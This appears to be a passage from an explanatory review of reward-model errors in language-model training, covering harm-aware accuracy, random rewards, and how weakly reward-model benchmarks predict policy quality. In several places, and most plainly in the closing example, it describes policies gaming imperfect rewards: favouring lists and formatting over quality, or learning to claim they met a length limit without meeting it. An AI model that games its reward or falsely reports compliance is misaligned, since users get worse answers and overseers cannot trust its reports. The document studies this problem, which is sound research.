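| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.050 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.400 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.150 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the best one because the policy produces it ten times as often. Probabilities add up to 1, so the best answer at first becomes less likely. Meanwhile the bad answers disappear and the average reward climbs towards 0.8, only 0.2 below the best answer's reward. The best answer is also rare by then, so its push is tiny.

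The delay can be very long. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the best answer's probability falls from 5% to about 0.02% before it recovers, and it takes more than 300,000 steps to reach 50% without the error, compared with fewer than 100 with it. A policy that learns from sampled answers might never recover, since at the low point it would write the best answer only about once in 5,000 samples. Shang and colleagues saw similar stalling with sampled answers.

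Checking reward variance at the start of training would not detect the problem. The starting variance is 0.82 under the true rewards and 0.19 with the error, and variance collapses only once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer.

The theory covers a single prompt and assumes exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. The policy is a linear softmax, so each answer has a fixed list of features and training only changes the weight of each feature. The main theorem also assumes that no two answers share features. For the rewards above, its proof applies only if the best answer starts with a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers start with a combined probability of 4–8%. The example doesn't meet these conditions, though it behaves as the theorem predicts.

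Real language models share parameters between answers, and this can reverse the conclusion. If the mediocre answer is the best answer with one sentence missing, making it more likely would probably make the best answer more likely too. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer need not delay training in such cases, and that scoring it low can stop the policy from ever reaching the best answer. If the features of the two answers point in opposite directions, the delay is longer than in the earlier example.

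### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The same reasoning gives five types of error. The examples below use the bread question. They assume the policy's average reward is 0, a full explanation deserves a reward of 1, and blaming warm kitchen air deserves −1.

| Effect | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The warm-air answer gets the top score, and the policy learns to write it |
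| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score | The warm-air answer gets 0.8, and the policy settles on it for a long time |
| Benign | A wrong score is below the policy's average | The warm-air answer gets −0.5, and the policy still learns to avoid it |
| Benign | The policy almost never writes the answer | A wrong answer in Latin gets 0.9, but the policy hardly ever writes Latin |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre answer gets a low score | "Because of the yeast" gets −1 instead of 0.8, and the policy moves straight to the full explanation |

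Whether a reward error is harmful or benign can depend on the policy. A score of −0.5 for the warm-air answer is benign when the policy's average score is 0. For a weaker policy with an average of −0.9, the same score is well above average and could slow training. A below-average score is also harmful if it goes to the best answer.

Errors on rare answers are benign only for a limited time. For features of length 1 and an error of size 1, the proof guarantees that the error shifts at most 1% of the policy's probability over one unit of training time (10 steps in the example above) if the policy produces the affected answers less than about once in a million times. Each further unit of training time makes this limit on frequency 22,000 times stricter. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a rare, worthless answer did harm only under strong optimization.

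### An accuracy measure that forgives some errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy, which counts a test example as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar r(x)\big\}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt, estimated from ten samples. With one rejected answer, the measure penalizes a wrong ranking unless both answers score below that average. If the average is 0.5, it penalizes a reward model that gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.6, because training would then push the policy towards the rejected answer, but not one that gives them 0.1 and 0.3.

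The measure can understate the harm a reward error does. In the first case, the preferred answer might be excellent, and training on the reward model would still make the policy avoid it. The formula can't account for this because preference labels don't show how good the preferred answer is.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, using 13 reward models and three runs for each combination. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth, as Razin and colleagues had. The table is based on their published results. The correlations are rank correlations between each measure and the gain in ground-truth reward. Regret is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model that scores highest on the measure.

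| Policy | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, plain accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies but made little difference for the other two. It could hardly have helped for the Qwen policy, because it changed no reward model's accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. The Qwen policy had not yet learned to follow instructions, and its answers presumably scored so low that few test answers scored below the policy's average.

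Harm-aware accuracy's perfect choices for the Llama policies were both the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B. It also ranked that model first for OLMo, but the model was the third worst of the 13 for that policy. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the improvement could partly be luck. The general trend still held when Shang and colleagues changed the dataset or the ground-truth model, or had a GPT model judge the answers. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts gave much worse predictions.

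Neither plain accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failure. The reward model internlm2-1.8b produced the best OLMo policy but made two other policies much worse than their starting versions. The smaller Llama policy beat its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons, and the Qwen policy did so in 19%. The reward model's plain accuracy of 82.8% was the sixth highest of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy was unremarkable.

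Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to test answers that the policy was unlikely to write. This did not help consistently, so errors on rare answers are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts policy quality so poorly. They suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward.

### When partial credit holds a policy back

If a task has two requirements, a developer can reward each one separately or reward only answers that meet both. The theory suggests that rewarding them separately is risky when one is much easier than the other, because answers that meet only the easy one are then common and mediocre.

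Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B and GRPO. They added the same two instructions, such as "start with a verb" and "begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet", to 4,000 prompts. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy started out better at one of the two instructions, it learned only that easier one with partial credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to write enough fully correct answers early on. Each training step used 1,536 answers, so if one answer in 10,000 followed both instructions, only about one step in seven would include such an answer. When the policy started out about equally good at both instructions, both kinds of reward usually worked.

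They found the same pattern with a Llama and an OLMo policy, but it doesn't always hold. For some other uneven pairs, Qwen learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and neither with the all-or-nothing reward. A developer could also start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing rewards later. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which this worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start, for tasks that the policy almost never solved at first.

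### Policies that improved on random rewards

In all of these examples, the rewards still contain some information about which answers are good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that information. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with several substitutes for correct rewards. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

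| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The policy's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Coin-flip rewards ranked answers no better than chance, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when trained with most of the substitute rewards, but Llama and OLMo policies usually stayed the same or got worse with the random and wrong ones.

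Shao and colleagues think that training brought out an ability the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this switch would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, about half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

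GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code under these rewards to clipping. Suppose the limit on each update is 20%. Once a word's probability has risen by more than that, clipping blocks further rewards for the word but lets through penalties, which lower its probability again. This can't happen to a word with a probability of 0.85, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. If its probability falls by more than 20%, clipping blocks further penalties but lets through rewards, which raise it again. On average, words that already have a high probability therefore become more likely. Without clipping, runs with random rewards improved or got worse by chance.

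Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this, calculating that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the policy anything useful. In their account, clipping mainly makes the policy's answers less varied, which doesn't in itself make them better. They also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may not be limited to Qwen2.5.

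Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word in a set published after its release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random and wrong rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

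Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the policy. This is good evidence that training on random rewards doesn't improve arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that memorisation caused the MATH-500 gains. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and the correct rewards here gave credit for close answers, which made them more informative than right-or-wrong rewards.

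Some of the gain may also come from underestimating the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat formatting around each question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the policy up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones. In quite a few cases, the trained policy was worse than the properly measured starting policy.

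These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the starting model matters. In its experiments, one version of a model changed more than another after training on identical answers and identical random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, but note that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

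A better policy therefore doesn't prove that its reward was accurate. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running a control with random or wrong rewards. On MATH-500, such a control would show that only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depended on the rewards being correct.

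## Reward model benchmarks tested against trained policies

Public benchmarks usually identify bad reward models, but they have not reliably ranked the good ones. Several groups have tested whether benchmark scores predict policy quality by training a policy with each of many reward models. Among reward models that had learned their task reasonably well, a higher score barely predicted a better policy. In one set of experiments, policy quality depended more on whether the reward model and the policy had started from the same model than on the benchmark score.

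### From RewardBench to RM-Bench

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, in 2024. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the score is ranking accuracy. The prompts fall into four categories:

- **Chat** has ordinary requests, many of them from existing chatbot tests.
- **Chat Hard** includes adversarial examples, with rejected answers that look good but miss the point of the request.
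- **Safety** checks whether the reward model prefers refusals for dangerous requests and real answers for harmless ones.
- **Reasoning** includes pairs of correct and buggy programs.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that reward models can too easily pass such benchmarks for the wrong reasons. A strong language model often wrote the preferred answer and a weak one the rejected answer, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style.

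In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the wrong one contains a subtle error. For example, two answers about Schrödinger's cat differ in one word, with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition". One public reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

RM-Bench has three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, even Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, was right only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with policy quality after PPO. Later PPO runs, described below, suggest that the correlation depends on which reward models one compares.

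### Nine reward models judged by 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to measure the policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 leading models. The other contains answers to maths, coding and other questions where software can check the answer.

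To find out which scores predict policy quality, they chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Chatbot Arena.
2. The reward model scored the answers. Its favourite became the preferred answer, and an answer from a randomly chosen place in its ranking became the rejected one. The random places were the same for every reward model.
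3. The policy trained on these pairs with DPO.
4. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained policies and three untrained models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the votes in PPE, and how its policy scored with Arena users.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
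| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The differences between the policies are modest. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, which means winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so training with those four reward models probably made little difference either way.

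Reward model size was a poor predictor of policy quality. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. InternLM2-7B produced a clearly better policy than InternLM2-20B, even though both come from the same developer.

The accuracies are low because the votes are noisy and the answers came from strong models. A panel of language model judges agreed with only 68.6% of the votes. A rule that prefers the longer answer agreed with 59.8%, outperforming three of the nine reward models. ArmoRM, which both Razin et al. and Shang et al. used as a simulated ground truth, barely beat that rule.

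Voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers doesn't seem to explain the results. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for length and formatting, the range narrowed only from 44 to 39 points, and the top five policies stayed in the same order.

### Which scores predicted the votes

A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the trained policy's Arena score. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was a weaker predictor, though maths questions predicted the score better than the other kinds.

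Measures that averaged over many answers predicted policy quality poorly. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 chat models in the benchmark, then compared the result with the users' ranking. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but was right on only 56.6% of individual pairs, and the policy trained with it did no better than the starting policy. Random errors cancel when a reward model judges thousands of answers by the same chat model, but not within the single preference pairs that DPO trains on.

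A reward model's performance in its weakest category predicted policy quality better than its average over categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. When accuracy was the measure, focusing on the weaker categories raised the correlation with policy quality to as much as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. But in this experiment the reward model labelled all the pairs before training, so the policy could not search for weaknesses as it trained. The harm more likely came from wrong labels on prompts in the weak categories.

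RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results across the nine reward models. This doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign in general, because all nine models had high scores and chance alone could easily produce a negative correlation with so few models.

### How reliable the correlation of 0.77 is

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and policy quality. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

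The interval would be wider still if it accounted for the number of measures tried. Frick and colleagues calculated 49 correlations from the human votes alone, using seven measures in each of seven categories. If 49 independent measures had no connection with policy quality, there would be a 31% chance that at least one would show a correlation of 0.77 or higher. Their measures overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but the highest of many correlations still tends to be an overestimate.

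The result also depends on the two Athene reward models. Across the nine rows of the table, accuracy and Arena score have a correlation of 0.71, which falls to 0.28 without those two models. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark also developed Athene. The Athene policies' high scores came from blind votes, so this overlap doesn't invalidate them, but the evidence from other developers' reward models is weak.

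The benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that has learned the tastes of Arena users should do well at every stage. Its accuracy on their votes may be less predictive of how well it would train a policy for another purpose. Frick and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for PPO, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model.

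### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The original reused many prompts from tests of policies, so a correlation between RewardBench scores and scores on those tests could partly reflect shared prompts.

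One of its six categories tests how reward models handle equally good answers, the problem that Viswanathan and colleagues described. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the score gap between correct and wrong colours must exceed the gaps among the correct ones.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which had not had preference training. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The factuality category was the best single predictor.

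That figure may not hold for stronger policies. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the answers with three better models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice between them mattered less. They used the weaker model because it gave a clearer signal.

### RewardBench 2 and PPO

The link between benchmark scores and policy quality was much weaker with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 of their own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data, which was also used to train most of the reward models, scored 60.3.

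The table shows 11 of the 17 runs. "Tülu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two preference datasets. The best-of-16 and PPO scores are averages over different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model built from | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
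| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
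| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The benchmark detected all three reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately corrupted by flipping labels. One scored 21.9%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned nothing useful, and training with it left the policy's score unchanged. Another scored 6.1% because it had learned to prefer wrong answers, and training with it lowered the policy's score by 16 points.

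Among the sound reward models, the RewardBench 2 score made almost no difference to policy quality. These nine of the 17 were built from Tülu models and trained on the Tülu data without flips, in some cases together with Skywork's data. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. In the Tülu 2 experiments, large differences in RewardBench scores also went with small differences between policies.

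Other benchmarks did no better. Malik and colleagues also tested these nine reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. The correlations with the PPO results, calculated from their tables, are:

| Benchmark | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.12 |
| RewardBench | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | −0.32 |
| PPE, checkable answers | −0.44 |

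With nine reward models, any correlation between about −0.66 and 0.66 is compatible with no relationship, so these results don't show that any of these benchmarks can pick the best of the nine.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, across a variety of settings. This may have made the policies look more alike than they were, because a policy that improved and then got worse would keep its peak score. A developer who can test policies regularly would also stop near the peak, but one who trains for a fixed time might see larger differences between policies.

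In these runs, training a reward model for two or three passes over its data produced policies as good as training it for one. This result may not apply to the T5 experiments, in which the most accurate reward models had trained the longest, because the T5 reward models may have made far more passes.

### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues built three of the 17 reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama. These three scored 69.4 to 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with them raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4.

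The reward model's starting model seems to be responsible. With both datasets and the same training settings, a reward model built from Tülu 3 8B SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4. Two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8, even though their benchmark scores were 4 to 5 points higher. The gap in policy scores remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

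Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began as the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. The amount of harm from such a small mismatch is surprising, and its cause is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built from. A Llama-based reward model might therefore have pushed the policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers.

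The problem could also lie in how PPO works. Many implementations start PPO's score-predicting model as a copy of the reward model. If that copy were poorly suited to the policy's text, training would suffer even if the reward model's scores were good. This would explain why the same reward models did well in best-of-n, which doesn't use a score-predicting model.

The effect may not be general. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded families such as Qwen. In other experiments, reward models from unrelated families worked well. InternLM2-7B produced one of the best Llama policies in the Arena experiment, although that policy was trained with DPO. Razin and colleagues improved Pythia policies using reward models based on Llama and Gemma. They trained the policies with RLOO, which has no score-predicting model.

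Malik and colleagues also attribute some of the losses to unfamiliar prompts. Two reward models were trained only on Skywork's data, while PPO used prompts from the Tülu data. These reward models scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark, but their policies scored 58.5 and 57.0, below the policies trained with the nine matched reward models. However, the two were also worse at best-of-16 than nearly all of the matched nine, so they may simply have been worse at judging the skills that the tests measured. Nvidia's experiments gave stronger evidence that prompts matter.

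Because of these results, Malik and colleagues recommend that people running PPO take the training recipe of the top reward model on the leaderboard and apply it to their own model, rather than simply download that reward model.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a benchmark can predict how well a policy will serve individual users. Each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions comes from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human raters found both answers generally good, so they differed mainly in how well they suited the person.

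The reward models were normally given only the question and the answers. The best one, also Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When it was also given the list of what the user wanted, it was right on 98–99%.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to train a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters through PPO without a KL penalty. A larger Qwen model graded the policy's answers against each person's list. Before training, the policy scored 0.136 on average.

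| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy score is 0.37. Two earlier personalised tests had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor of policy quality, since the 95% confidence interval for 0.37 runs from roughly −0.63 to 0.91. Ma and colleagues calculated narrow intervals for each reward model's accuracy, which rests on about 1,000 pairs per subject, but those intervals don't measure the uncertainty in the correlation.

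InternLM2-1.8B was barely better than guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the rank correlation would be 0.90. A developer relying on the benchmark in this experiment would have rejected a reward model that worked well. Its policy may have done well because the model rewarded something that wasn't personal but still raised the grade, such as covering many points in one answer.

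Some of the PPO runs also appear to have broken down. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, well below the starting policy. The runs used no KL penalty, so the ranking may partly reflect which ones happened to stay stable.

### Why a benchmark can reject bad reward models without ranking good ones

How well a benchmark seems to predict policy quality depends on how varied the tested reward models are. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with policy scores. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72, mainly because the remaining Llama-based models scored high on the benchmark but produced poor policies.

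Part of the explanation is purely statistical. Suppose policy quality rises in a straight line with the benchmark score, with the same amount of random scatter at every score, and that the correlation across all reward models is $r$. In a group whose benchmark scores are spread only $k$ times as widely, the expected correlation is

$$r'=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}.$$

The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-n would fall to 0.40 among reward models whose scores were spread a quarter as widely. Developers usually choose from a similarly narrow group, because they have already ruled out the bad models. Even for best-of-16, the correlation between benchmark scores and results across the nine matched reward models falls from 0.72 to 0.35 when the lowest-scoring model is removed.

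For PPO, the narrower range of scores only partly explains the low correlation among the nine matched reward models. Across all 12 models, including the three with flipped labels, benchmark score and policy quality have a correlation of 0.88. The scores of the nine are spread about 0.31 times as widely as those of all 12, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 among the nine, but the actual correlation is −0.26. The relationship is probably not a straight line, with policy quality no longer rising once the reward model is good enough.

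All nine policies scored close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached. Something other than the reward model may have limited them, such as the policy's size, the training prompts or the KL penalty. A reward model that gets most comparisons right may already lead the policy to make nearly every improvement it can under those conditions. The remaining differences between the nine policies were no larger than expected from chance. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and two runs of the same setup in the Tülu 2 experiments had differed by 0.5.

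A benchmark with fixed answers may miss important differences between good reward models. It can't show how a reward model will score the answers that a particular policy writes later in training, or whether the reward model and the policy are compatible. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to a popular benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may be a sign of such tuning.

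Measuring a reward model's calibration, or how well its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, may add little to measuring its accuracy. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy, so the two measures would often favour the same reward models. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, a measure similar to calibration barely predicted policy quality.

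## Two reward models with equal scores and opposite results

Two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can have very different effects on the same policy. In one experiment from 2026, a policy kept improving with one reward model and collapsed with the other. The researchers attribute the difference to the second reward model often picking the better answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's formatting. When they trained reward models to give better reasons, the resulting policies improved too. But their strongest evidence that good reasons predict good policies depends largely on a single reward model.

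### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models. RRM-32B has 32 billion parameters, and its developers trained it specifically to compare answers. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose language model less than half that size. Their accuracies were within a point of each other on the HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE human-vote benchmarks.

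They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The reward was 1 if the policy's answer won and −1 if it lost.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a set of tests covering maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues don't list that policy's score, but the correlations they report imply an average of about 54.8. The other policy scored 59.1, and Qwen3-8B had scored 53.9 before training. The collapse therefore either reversed most of an earlier gain or continued after the measurement they used.

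### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict reached for an unsound reason. In their example, a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and gives three tips in a bulleted list. The other explains the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. The first answer is better because it is kinder. The reward model scores it higher because a list is easier to scan, but an accuracy test still counts the verdict as correct.

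To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference reason for each comparison and then check whether the reward model's reason identified the same decisive difference. For comparison $i$, let $l_i$ be the correct verdict and $\hat l_i$ the reward model's verdict, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the reasons match and 0 if they don't. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts with a reason that doesn't match:

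$$S=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i=l_i \text{ and } v_i=0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i=l_i]}.$$

The fidelity score is the share of all $N$ comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason are right:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i=l_i \text{ and } v_i=1]=\text{accuracy}\times(1-S).$$

The two reward models differed much more in their reasons than in their verdicts:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
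|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B therefore had a fidelity score of 30.6%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

A reward model that compares two answers can easily pick the right one by accident, because there are only two options. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning. But when models compared two answers, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's came with a flawed critique.

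### How a wrong reason becomes a habit

A reward model that only looks for lists can do well on a benchmark if good answers tend to contain them. If the better answer is the one with a list in 75% of test pairs, this reward model will be 75% accurate. Training a policy on its verdicts breaks the connection between lists and quality:

1. The policy writes four answers to the message about the presentation: a kind list, a cold list, a kind paragraph and a cold paragraph.
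2. The reward model prefers both lists to the reference answer, so they earn 1 each. The paragraphs earn −1 each.
3. The average reward is 0, so training makes both lists more likely and both paragraphs less likely. The cold list gains as much as the kind one.
4. After many such updates, nearly every answer is a list. The average reward has risen from 0 to almost 1, but still only half of the answers are kind.
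5. Every answer now earns about the same reward, so the reward can't correct the policy if it gets worse in other ways. If squeezing advice into bullets crowds out sympathy, quality falls while the reward stays high.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3 policies wrote longer answers with more bold text and more paragraph breaks after DPO on an ordinary reward model's choices.

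A policy could also learn to claim it has followed an instruction when it hasn't. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right answer partly because the answer's heading described the adverts as under 100 characters, whereas the stronger o3 checked their length. A policy trained on o3-mini's judgments might learn to write the heading and ignore the limit.

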